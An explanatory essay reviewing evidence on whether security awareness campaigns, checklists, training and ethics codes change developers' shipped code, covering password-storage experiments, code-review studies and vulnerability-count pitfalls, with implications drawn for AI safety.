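# Do awareness campaigns change engineering practice? Evidence from software security and what it implies for AI safety

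## What would show that a campaign changed engineering practice?

Software security is the work of writing programs that attackers cannot turn against their users. For more than two decades, companies, governments and volunteer groups have tried to improve it by teaching developers about common flaws, handing out checklists, building safer tools and passing laws. The question of which efforts changed the code that companies ship also matters for AI safety, where people promoting safety norms among developers rely heavily on guidelines, courses, open letters and pledges. People in software security have tried the same methods for longer, on the same sort of engineers and partly in the same companies, and researchers can check the results against a public record of flaws.

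Software security is also a comparatively easy case. A security flaw usually has a clear definition and a known repair, while many problems in AI safety lack one or both. If knowledge alone is not enough to get an easy, well-understood repair into products, it is probably not enough when the repair is difficult or unknown.

An awareness campaign is an organised effort to change what engineers know or care about, without changing their tools or legal duties. Good evidence that one worked would show that engineers who went through it ship fewer flaws than comparable engineers who did not, when someone searches both groups' code equally hard. Very little research comes near that standard.

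### Vulnerabilities and their classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Vulnerabilities with the same cause form a vulnerability class. One of the best-known classes is SQL injection, which concerns databases that take their instructions in the language SQL. A website that looks up a customer's balance might build the instruction by gluing in whatever name the visitor typed:

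```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

Suppose the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`. The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command: find every row where the name is Tom or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the site fetches every customer's balance. The repair is a parameterised query:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
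run(query, name)
```

Here the database receives the command first and the name separately, so nothing in the name can alter the command. Given the same malicious input, the database searches for a customer with that whole string as a name and finds nobody. The input comes from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for web security.

MySQL, a widely used database, has offered this repair since 2004. In 2024, after attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an alert, *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024). They criticised manufacturers for continuing to ship products with the flaw despite two decades of widespread knowledge about it. SQL injection rose from third to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software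 Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking by the American non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of weakness types.

That history is weak evidence that education failed, because nobody knows how many injectable queries developers would have written without it. A ranking also only compares vulnerability classes with each other, so a class can rise in the ranking while becoming less common.

### Four kinds of intervention

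In *Understanding the how and the why*, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues list the usual proposals for making software more secure: more education, better tools, and security work built into the development process. They add that companies will never adopt all of these and need to know which help most. Legal and commercial pressure is a fourth approach.

Awareness and education change what developers know or care about, but leave their tools and duties the same. Examples include a course on SQL injection, a conference talk, and a published list of common flaws.

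Checklists and processes make security part of routine work. A reviewer's checklist might include checking that every query uses parameters, or a team might have to discuss possible attacks before writing code. The least demanding version is prompting, which means telling developers at the time of a task that security matters for it.

A safe default is a tool, language, library or setting that gives the secure result unless someone chooses otherwise. For example, a database library can accept only parameterised queries unless the developer asks for a raw one. This protects the developer's customers even if the developer has never heard of SQL injection. CISA and the FBI recommend such libraries.

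A mandate is a requirement backed by a penalty or by refusal of access. It can come from a law, a large buyer, an app store or an employer.

Real programmes mix these. A company that starts a training drive may buy a code scanner in the same month and make its use compulsory, and any improvement can then be credited only to the combination. The distinction still matters because people disagree about where to put the effort. Wurster and van Oorschot argued in 2008 that the security community put too much faith in educating developers and should build and enforce technical solutions instead. Ryan quotes that argument in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Secure coding in organisations*, and answers that programmers need both because no single measure covers so broad a problem. The disagreement is about effects, and for training, at least, Ryan found no measured effect sizes that could settle it.

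### From knowledge to harm

A campaign that works does so through a chain of outcomes, each of which depends on the one before.

| Outcome | In the case of SQL injection | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer can explain why the glued-together query is dangerous | Quiz or self-rating |
| Intention | The developer means to use parameters | Survey question |
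| Behaviour | The developer does use them, on a working day with a deadline | Set task, observation |
| Vulnerabilities shipped | The released product has fewer injectable queries | Inspection of released code, public reports |
| Harm | Attackers steal less data | Records of attacks |

A campaign can raise awareness without reducing break-ins, because any step between the two can fail. Ryan cites one study in which developers storing passwords didn't use their security knowledge unless someone asked them to, and another in which developers tolerated known security problems because these reduced support calls. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), a study of how programmers review each other's code, names two obstacles: missing knowledge, and the fact that security is not developers' main concern. A course might teach the missing knowledge without changing developers'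 priorities. Even removing half of a product's vulnerabilities may not reduce break-ins if attackers need only one.

Safe defaults let a developer ship a safe query without knowing about the risk or intending to avoid it, so a default that worked would still look like a failure on a quiz. A fair comparison of the four kinds of intervention therefore has to measure behaviour or, better, vulnerabilities shipped.

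Much of the research on awareness does not measure whether practice changed. In *Raising Security Awareness using Cybersecurity Challenges in Embedded Programming Courses* (2021), players of a security game agreed in a survey that it had improved their skills. The paper takes this as a good sign for their later coding, but the evidence is the players' own assessment of themselves. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021) also relies on self-assessment. It recommends awareness campaigns even though it acknowledges that developers may be poor judges of whether they follow the guidelines. *Less is More* (2022) measured behaviour by comparing how many code reviewers spotted vulnerabilities with and without security instructions. That is far better evidence, but it comes from an exercise and does not show what the same reviewers do at work a month later.

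Ryan systematically reviewed the literature and found no earlier work that focused on whether secure-coding training is associated with more secure code, let alone causes it. Some studies had addressed the question in passing, but their findings contradict one another.

### Why vulnerability counts mislead

An impatient evaluator might skip the surveys and count publicly recorded vulnerabilities instead, expecting the count to fall if a campaign worked. The CVE programme, which gives individual vulnerabilities their identifying numbers, publishes thousands of new entries every month.

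Counts of reported flaws need not reflect a campaign's effect, because a campaign affects only how many flaws engineers write. A flaw enters the record only if someone also chooses to examine the software, finds the flaw and reports it, and a database accepts the report. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes how each of these steps distorts the totals. Christey and Martin both ran large vulnerability databases and were tired of the statistics that others made from them. They recall that in August 2008 a single researcher with a rudimentary method caused a visible spike in ten years of data on one class of flaw.

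In 2026 the same thing happened on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) records 3,009 CVE entries in November 2025, a low month, and 17,223 in November 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. In a separate analysis of serious flaws, Epoch AI (2026) attributes part of the rise to easier discovery and suspects that more people also became interested in looking. A security team that ran a course in the spring and judged it by these totals in the autumn would have concluded that even an effective course had failed.

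Reporting rules also change. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) examined the first four months of the year, when 20,293 CVE entries appeared against a forecast of 13,873. Two organisations accounted for most of the excess. GitHub, the code-hosting company, filed 4,313 entries, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own scheme. The security firm VulnCheck filed 837, up from 26. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure. That is a reasonable inference from who filed the entries, but the entries don't measure how many flaws programmers were writing. The pattern also didn't last long. Gamblin's revised forecast for November was 5,593 entries, about a third of the number that arrived.

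Databases do not even count flaws the same way. Christey and Martin point out that one database may give ten flaws a single number while another gives them ten. Greig (2026), writing for the news site The Record, reported that Google's security researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, about twice as many. Epoch AI's count for the same months nearly tripled, from 4,275 to 12,252.

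A company that writes twice as much code with the same care will produce about twice as many vulnerabilities. Researchers correct for this with vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities found per million lines of code. This helps, but density includes only the vulnerabilities that people find, so it rises with search effort just as raw counts do. It also depends on the age of the code, since old code has often had many of its flaws fixed.

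Comparing companies that offer security training with those that don't is also difficult, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. In Ryan's survey of 962 developers, 39.6% said someone had offered them training relevant to security or privacy. Employers who offer it may also have a security team, a testing budget or customers who ask about security. Any of these could be a confounder, meaning another possible explanation for the result. The bias can also make training look less effective than it is, as when a company buys training because it has just had a breach.

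Counts of reported vulnerabilities can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. A company's developers write a million lines of code a year, containing 100 vulnerabilities, and outside researchers find and report 20% of them. A security programme then halves the number of vulnerabilities the developers write, but in the same year the researchers get a better search tool and start finding and reporting 60%. The number of reported vulnerabilities rises from 20 to 30, even though the developers wrote half as many.

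| | The company, before | The company, after | A similar company without the programme, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities written | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share found | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Vulnerabilities still hidden | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Reports rose by half in a year when the programme was a great success. The last column shows the true effect, because the similar company, exposed to the same search tool, has twice as many reports. But this comparison works only if the search effort rose equally at both companies. Suppose the programme also taught employees to hunt for flaws and report them, so that the trained company found all 50 of its flaws. It would then have 50 reports against the other company's 60, which would hide most of the benefit.

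Some analysts prefer to count only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, which is a closer measure of harm. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that known exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while CVE entries rose by 45%. Google's count, in Greig's report, was 141 in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. The two trackers evidently don't count the same things over the same periods. Changes in reporting also affect counts of exploited flaws. VulnCheck links a large increase from 2024 onwards to organisations that had begun numbering flaws in WordPress plugins, small add-ons for websites, in bulk. Attackers may also take years to use a flaw, so recent totals are incomplete.

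### Designs that could settle the question

The cleanest remedy is random assignment. A company randomly chooses which teams take a course, and afterwards the same testers spend the same number of hours on each team's code. Random choice tends to balance the other differences between the teams, and the fixed hours keep search effort equal. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers can measure a group before and after a change and compare it with a similar group that did not go through the change, as in the last column of the table. They can also use a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who is affected. For example, a law may take effect in one country but not in its neighbour, or an app store may impose a rule on only some products. The researchers then have to argue that nothing else important happened to only one group at the same time.

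All of these have drawbacks. Fulton and colleagues observe that controlled studies allow clear comparisons but restrict people to small programs, while studies of real code repositories compare projects with very different aims and reveal little of what the developers were thinking. As a compromise, they studied fourteen student teams who spent a three-week course building the same smart-home controller and attacking each other's versions. The researchers reviewed all the code themselves, so they could count the flaws that the attackers missed, which public databases cannot record. The attackers missed 19 of the 80 flaws still present when building ended. But every team was told to care about security, so the study has no comparison group that could show the effect of a campaign.

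Trials that follow trained developers into their ordinary work are very rare, partly because a small trial would record too few vulnerabilities to be convincing. Suppose a developer ships one detectable vulnerability a year on average, and a course halves that rate. With 20 developers in each group, we would expect 20 vulnerabilities from the untrained group and 10 from the trained group after a year. If the course had no effect, chance would still split 30 vulnerabilities at least that unevenly about one time in ten. A convincing trial would need many more developers or several more years, and a manager willing to withhold the course from half the staff throughout. It is much easier to have developers spend a few hours on the same small program, in which a particular flaw is common enough to count.

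## Does asking for security, or handing over a checklist, change the code?

Password storage suits an experiment of that kind because many programs need it, the right method is well known, and a researcher can tell from the finished code whether the developer used it. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, because anyone who steals a database of plain passwords has them all. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the visitor types and compares the result with the stored hash. The site should also mix a random string, called a salt, into each password so that two users with the same password get different hashes, and repeat the hashing many times to slow down an attacker who is guessing passwords. Ready-made functions such as bcrypt handle all of this.

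### Forty students and a registration page

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn 100 euros and up to eight hours in a lab to build the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java tools and didn't mention security. Of the 20 students told to store the passwords securely, 12 did, compared with none of the other 20.

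Most of that gap came from whether students tried to protect the passwords at all. Only two of the unprompted students tried, and both gave up, while 14 of the prompted students tried. The six prompted students who never tried wanted a working page first, even though security was the stated goal. All six blamed technical difficulties, and one never reached the passwords because the database connection wouldn't work.

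Ignorance explains only part of the result. In the exit survey, eight of the 20 unprompted students didn't know that hashing and salting mattered, and two more believed their insecure code was secure. The other ten, including the two who had tried and given up, at least knew that the passwords needed protection. The remaining eight had left it out, some because the task didn't mention it and some because they cared more about getting the page to work. The researchers warn that students may have misreported in either direction, since it is embarrassing to admit either not knowing or not bothering. If the answers are roughly right, a course on password storage could have helped about half the group.

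Half the students used Spring, a Java framework (a ready-made skeleton for web programs) with a built-in function that handles the hashing, the salt and the repetitions. The other half used JavaServer Faces, or JSF, and had to put those parts together themselves. All seven Spring students who stored passwords securely scored 6 on the researchers' seven-point security scale. The five JSF students who did so scored between 2 and 6 and averaged 4.3.

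The Spring scores were uniform because Spring left students little to decide. A JSF student had to choose a hashing method, a number of repetitions and a way of making the salt, and looked for the answers on websites of varying age. One copied 1,000 repetitions from a 2013 tutorial, although the US standards agency recommended 10,000 at the time. Another combined code from four websites and ended up without a salt. All 12 successful students had pasted their security code from the web, and nobody who wrote their own succeeded. Part of Spring's advantage may therefore come from the examples people post about it. With so few students, the difference between the frameworks could also be chance. The p-value was 0.051, or 0.20 after correction for testing several hypotheses.

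Ten of the unprompted students had Spring's password function available, and none ended up using it. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), the same team's earlier paper on the first 20 students, had already concluded that background knowledge and an optional secure function were not enough. Because the function was optional and not a default, the experiment provides little evidence about what safe defaults do in production.

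### Developers with a paying client

The students knew that no real person would use their website, and 15 of the 28 who handed in insecure code said they would have done it properly for an employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired freelancers through Freelancer.com without telling them that the job was research. The researchers posed as a start-up with a sports photo-sharing site whose developer had just left. They chose this story after a pilot freelancer mistook the original university-themed task for homework. Forty-three freelancers delivered usable code. They had a median of six years' Java experience, and all worked with JSF. The researchers randomly varied whether the job description asked for secure storage and whether they offered 100 or 200 euros.

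The freelancers behaved much like the students. Excluding one who suspected the job was a study, 13 of the 21 asked for security stored the passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the task with freelancers who knew they were in a study and got similar numbers.

| Participants | Secure, security not mentioned | Secure, security requested |
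|---|---|---|
| Students in a lab | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Freelancers who believed the job was real | 4 of 21 (19%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 (24%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |

Paying more had no clear effect on security. Of the first submissions, 11 of 22 were secure at 200 euros and 6 of 20 at 100 euros, a difference that chance could explain in groups this small. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the description asked for security, 11 of 31 accepted the 100-euro offer and 14 of 20 accepted the 200-euro one. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted 100 euros and 11 of 14 accepted 200. The researchers eventually paid everyone 200 euros.

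The freelancers who turned down the low-paid job when it asked for security may have been the ones who would have done it badly, which would exaggerate the effect of asking. At 200 euros, though, acceptance rates were similar with and without the request, and 8 of 12 submissions were secure with it, against 3 of 10 without it. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the effect isn't only due to who accepted the job.

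When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in clear text, the researchers pointed this out, as an ordinary client might, and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who got this message, 12 then added a hash. Half of the 18 sent a new version within about three hours. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, while another asked for 20 euros more. So most of these developers could have hashed the passwords from the start.

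The other six responded to the message with a method that did not protect the passwords. Three used Base64, which rewrites data in letters and digits so that it travels intact through email and similar systems. In Base64 the word "password" becomes `cGFzc3dvcmQ=`, which looks scrambled, but anyone can turn it back with a free tool and no key. One freelancer assured the client that "It is very tough to decrypt". Over the whole study, eight of the 43 freelancers used Base64, five of them in their first submission. Four of the eight had read a request for security in the job description. Six others used reversible encryption, and most of them built the key from the website's name.

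Many of the solutions that passed were also poor. The researchers counted any hash as secure, including MD5, an old function that attackers can break quickly. Of the 29 freelancers who eventually hashed the passwords, nine used MD5 with no salt and scored 1 point out of 7. If we count only first submissions that scored at least 5, the gap shrinks to 6 of 21 with a request against 2 of 21 without, which could easily be chance. Among the students who had received the instruction, 3 of the 10 using JSF reached 5 points, about the same rate as the freelancers, as did 7 of the 10 using Spring. Asking got developers to add some security, but its quality depended heavily on their tools and what they already knew.

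A milder prompt had the same limit. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) examined whether writing a specification would prime developers to store passwords properly. Some developers thought of the right threats, but their knowledge of best practice was out of date, and they believed they were storing passwords correctly when their scores showed otherwise.

ACM has issued a corrigendum to the 2019 freelancer paper, so exact counts are best checked there. The main finding doesn't depend on that paper alone. Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), added 36 developers employed by companies, the group that matters most for the question of shipped products. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers. Both the request for security and the choice of framework still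 made a significant difference among them, so experience evidently didn't make asking unnecessary.

Developers were bad at predicting whether they would store passwords securely without being asked. Of the 14 prompted students who believed they had stored the passwords securely, nine said they would have done so without the instruction, but only two of the 20 unprompted students had tried. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely whether or not the client asks, but 14 of them had sent an insecure first submission. In a survey of developers' habits, most of these people would have appeared careful.

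### Asking reviewers, with and without a checklist

Most companies have a second developer read new code before it goes into the product. Asking this reviewer to consider security might have a different effect, since the reviewer's job is already to find faults. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues recruited 150 people online, 71% of them with three or more years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. The program wrote the user's email address and readable password to a log file when the database reported an error, and it hashed passwords with MD5.

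The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One received ordinary instructions. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same message plus a checklist, and had to answer yes, no or irrelevant to each item. One of these groups got a general checklist of 22 items, cut down from OWASP's list of 78. The other got a tailored checklist of seven items, which were all relevant to this code and covered both flaws.

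| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security not mentioned | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The percentages here come from the counts. The paper prints 61% for the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.

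Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who received security instructions were "eight times more likely" to detect a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Without any mention of security, 8 reviewers found at least one of the two flaws and 25 found neither, so the odds of finding one were 8/25, or 0.32. In the three groups that received instructions, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were 84/33, or 2.55, which is about eight times as high. As percentages, 24% of reviewers found a flaw without the instructions and 72% found one with them, so instructed reviewers were three times as likely to succeed. That is still a very large effect for a couple of sentences of instruction.

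The experiment has some limitations. Of the 522 people who opened it, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. Reviewers who hear that an experimenter is interested in security will also guess that there is a security flaw to find, but few code changes at work contain one. The experiment also measured only whether people found the planted flaws, but a reviewer who spends time on security may miss an ordinary bug or raise false alarms that somebody else has to deal with.

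Neither checklist produced a detectable gain over the plain request, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For the MD5 flaw, the tailored checklist group did 7 percentage points better than the request-only group, with a margin of error from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. For the password in the log, the rates were identical.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Fifteen said they already knew about the MD5 problem. Those who missed it despite having a checklist usually said they lacked the knowledge, and one had looked at MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. An item asking whether the program uses a strong algorithm doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is strong. Some reviewers had read the list only after finishing the review, or hadn't paid attention to it. But several went back to the code because of an item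 and then saw the password in the log. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, though ten said they could have detected the flaws without it.

### Checklists elsewhere

Results for checklists in older forms of code inspection are just as mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Three other studies they cite, two of them on written software requirements, found no significant difference between inspectors with and without a checklist. Much of this research used students as participants.

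A study of released software was more encouraging. Smarjov compared companies' use of the OWASP checklist during development with the flaws that outsiders later reported through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to look for vulnerabilities. According to Braz and colleagues' summary, outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed the checklist. This measure is much closer to real-world security than whether developers catch a planted flaw in an exercise. But nobody assigned the checklist at random, so another factor, such as a stricter manager, could account for the difference.

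Surgeons have tested checklists on a far larger scale. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied the introduction of a World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. Among other steps, the team confirms the patient's identity and the place to cut before an operation, and counts the instruments afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The study compared about 3,700 patients before the change with about 4,000 after it, and had no comparison hospitals.

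Then Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a modest reduction in deaths, but hardly with one close to half.

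Several things could explain the contrast. Ontario's hospitals started with lower death rates, so they had less room to improve. The eight hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part, and researchers helped their staff use the checklist. When a hospital adopts a checklist because of a province-wide policy, staff may tick the boxes without having the conversation the form is supposed to start. Some of the improvement in the first study may also have had other causes, since it had no control group. A checklist associated with a large improvement at committed pilot sites can be associated with almost none when everyone adopts it, and software companies that read about a successful pilot should expect a similar difference.

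### A code of ethics

Codes of ethics are more general than checklists. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had one since 1972 and intends it "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

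Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 short scenarios drawn mostly from real dilemmas. In one, a developer can either copy the company's source code to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at work.

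The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among students or professionals. In the hard drive scenario, 84% of the professionals with the code chose to stay late, as did 84% of those without it. In a second scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the same option, compared with 50% of those without it. A gap of that size is not surprising among 22 comparisons, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, samples like these could miss a modest effect. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code to read, while others found no effect.

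The strongest association in the data was with mentioning a news story, not with seeing the code of ethics. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences may influence developers more than principles do. That may be right, but students who follow such news may have different views to begin with.

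### Why a specific request works

The experiments don't quite establish that specific requests work and general principles don't, because their control groups had different starting points. A student building a registration page had dozens of things to think about, and nothing in the task drew attention to the passwords. In the ethics experiment, every scenario presented the dilemma directly, and the control group had also just read about strong ethical standards. Everybody was already thinking about ethics, so the code of ethics could add little as a reminder. Similarly, the researchers compared reviewers who received a security checklist with a group that already knew to look for security problems. A checklist might well have helped reviewers who had heard nothing about security, but no group received a checklist alone.

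If this reading is correct, a request works mainly by directing attention. An experiment by Acar and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues discuss, offers some support. Acar's team gave 307 GitHub users three short tasks, one of which was to complete a single function for storing login details. Nobody mentioned security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords in readable form. This may be partly because they had more experience than the Bonn students, but the task was also so narrow that they could hardly avoid thinking about how to store a password.

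Besides drawing attention to security, a request settles who is responsible for it. Ten freelancers said a client who wants security should put it in the task description. When the client asked for it afterwards, one wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements." Three of the reviewers who had received no security instructions thought finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. Unless the client has asked for security, a developer who spends three hours on password storage may be doing unpaid work.

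The request to the freelancers also came from someone who could reject their work, which makes it a little like a mandate and stronger than a poster or a conference talk with the same message. The students faced no such pressure, since the researchers were paying them for their time, and most of them still tried when told to. So the threat of rejection can't be essential, though it may add to the effect of asking.

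A general expectation from an employer seems to do much less. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people with code review experience, 126 of whom worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security. When asked what kinds of problems they look for, only nine of the 182 mentioned security. Once the questions turned to security, 111 said they always consider it. In an experiment by Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, freelancers who reviewed password-storage code said they felt responsible for security, but almost half still wanted to release the insecure code.

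### Would the effect last?

All these experiments measured the response to a single request on a single task. They did not test how people respond after seeing the same reminder many times, as employees would if their company added a line about security to every assignment.

The effect will probably fade once the request becomes routine. Suppose that one code change in 50 contains a security flaw and that a developer reviews five changes a day. Even a perfect reviewer would find only one flaw every two weeks on average, and people who rarely find what they are searching for tend to search less carefully. An experimenter's request is also unusual, so the reviewer infers that this piece of code deserves a closer look. Reviewers would soon stop making that inference if the same request appeared on every task.

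The effect of a reminder might last longer if it appeared only where it applied, for example on changes that touch passwords or payment data. The one reviewer in *Less is More* who found the password in the log without prompting worked at a bank, and said the bank sends warning emails about this kind of mistake, such as card numbers ending up in logs. That is only one person, but the emails were about a particular error and the reviewer evidently remembered them.

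A company could test at modest cost whether the reminder's effect lasts. It could attach the reminder to a randomly chosen half of its code reviews for six months, plant a few flaws and remove them before release, and compare how much difference the reminder made in the first and last months.

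## Do training and awareness lists reduce the vulnerabilities developers ship?

A reminder can't help a developer who believes that Base64 protects a password. Training is meant to supply the missing knowledge. It is much less clear whether trained developers write safer code, because most studies measured what developers knew or what they thought of the course.

### Test scores and self-reports

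Dark Reading's *Study* (2013) describes how Denim Group, a services firm, tested about 600 application developers before and after giving them a course in secure development. Most had previously taken less than three days of security training. Their average score on 15 questions rose from 59% to 74%, or about two more right answers.

In the first round of results, developers with more than seven years' experience did no better than those with less than three, so people evidently don't pick this knowledge up on the job. Most developers knew how to recognise cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in another visitor's browser, but couldn't say how to fix it.

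The gain from the course is less informative. Almost anyone does better on a test after a lesson on the same material, and Dark Reading mentions neither an untrained comparison group nor a later test. The developers also estimated that they had cut their vulnerabilities by 70%. Denim Group's chief executive concluded that good training reduces vulnerabilities, but his firm had taught the course and so had an interest in that conclusion.

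A survey of 129 software professionals by the research firm EMA has similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *Trained developers get rid of more vulnerabilities than code scanning tools*, continuous training greatly improved code security at over 60% of the organisations that adopted it. Of the respondents with continuous training, 28.8% said they had stopped over 90% of vulnerabilities before release. That is at most 37 people, and it's hard to see how they could know, since they would have to count the flaws in their released products that nobody had found yet. The article doesn't name a sponsor. It quotes two people in favour of more training, one from EMA and one from Security Journey, which sells such training. Neither the test nor the survey deserves much weight as evidence about code.

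### What developers learn at work

In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), from Siemens and several universities, asked 194 industrial developers about three common weaknesses in the programming language they mainly used. In 71% of the answers, developers said they knew the weakness, and in the same share they said they understood its possible consequences. But they said they could recognise it in code in only 49% of the answers, and write code without it in 50%. The participants rated themselves and chose to take part, but the results suggest that telling developers a weakness exists would add little for most of them, and that practice in finding and repairing it might add more.

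When developers gave reasons for ignoring secure coding guidelines, twelve said that security wasn't a requirement, nine said that their company concentrated on products, and only four mentioned limited knowledge. In the pilot for the survey, *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry*, 85.5% of developers recognised that the guidelines were important, but only 36.5% agreed that their company checked whether projects followed them, which a course can do little to change.

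Siemens also trains its developers with one-day games in which teams answer questions about vulnerable code and repair it. Gasiba, Lechner and Pinto-Albuquerque (2021), in *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments*, report on 13 events with more than 200 players. Players liked the events, and in a survey after four of them, 76% of the answers about what players had learned were positive. Players agreed most strongly that they understood the importance of secure coding guidelines. Feeling prepared to handle secure coding at work was one of the two lowest-rated items, although the average answer was still positive.

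Gasiba and colleagues argue that it is impractical to measure whether the games improve code quality, because developers change jobs, and languages, technologies and attacks keep changing. That seems too pessimistic. Untrained developers go through the same changes, so a large enough randomised comparison could allow for them. A smaller test would be easier and would at least measure skill instead of confidence. In the later events, players repaired code on a platform that automatically checks it for known vulnerabilities, so the trainers could have given a random half of the players an unfamiliar exercise in the morning and the other half the same exercise in the evening, after the game.

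Developers may also mean very different things when they say they have had training. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024), in *Training Developers to Code Securely*, examined what training the developers in Ryan's survey had been offered. Of the 381 who reported an offer, 306 described it, and only 220 of those described training in secure coding. Another 40 described general advice for computer users, such as how to avoid phishing. Of the 220 developers, 35 seemed to have continuous training and 31 had an annual or one-off session. Only 11 mentioned anything like mentoring. One developer was told to "Read this document that says we are security focused" and sign it. Another missed the session because of project pressures. Most answers were very short, so more developers probably had mentoring or regular sessions than mentioned them.

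Ryan and colleagues also reviewed published interview and observation studies and listed what good training should have. It should fit the developer's own language and work, continue over time and include exercises, and the employer should set aside hours for it. These recommendations are sensible, but they come from what developers and companies valued, and nobody has measured which of them lead to safer code. If much of the training amounts to signing a document, a study that simply compares trained with untrained developers could find no effect even if good courses work.

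### Contests that examined the code

Few studies compared the code of trained and untrained developers, and the results are confusing. In a laboratory experiment, Oliveira and colleagues had developers modify and comment on vulnerable code, and reported that having taken security classes had a significant effect on the scores. But Ryan and colleagues point out that the correlation in the table is −0.313, which would mean that developers who had taken classes did slightly worse. Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the text or the table was right.

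The most informative code comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams write a program, attack the other teams' programs and then repair the flaws found in their own. Parker et al. (2019), in a paper of the same name, analysed 130 programs from three contests in 2015 and 2016. The teams built a secure log file in the first, a cash machine that communicates with its bank in the second, and a database with different permissions for different users in the third. Many contestants took part as the final project of a series of online courses on software security, cryptography, usable security and hardware security. The rest were mostly university students from outside the courses.

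Everyone in the first contest had passed the courses, had recently studied cryptography, and knew that other teams would attack their work. Yet many of their programs lacked encryption or authentication codes, which reveal whether someone has altered the data. Parker et al. presume that the participants didn't appreciate the need for protection. They might have done worse without the courses, but passing a course didn't ensure that people used what it taught.

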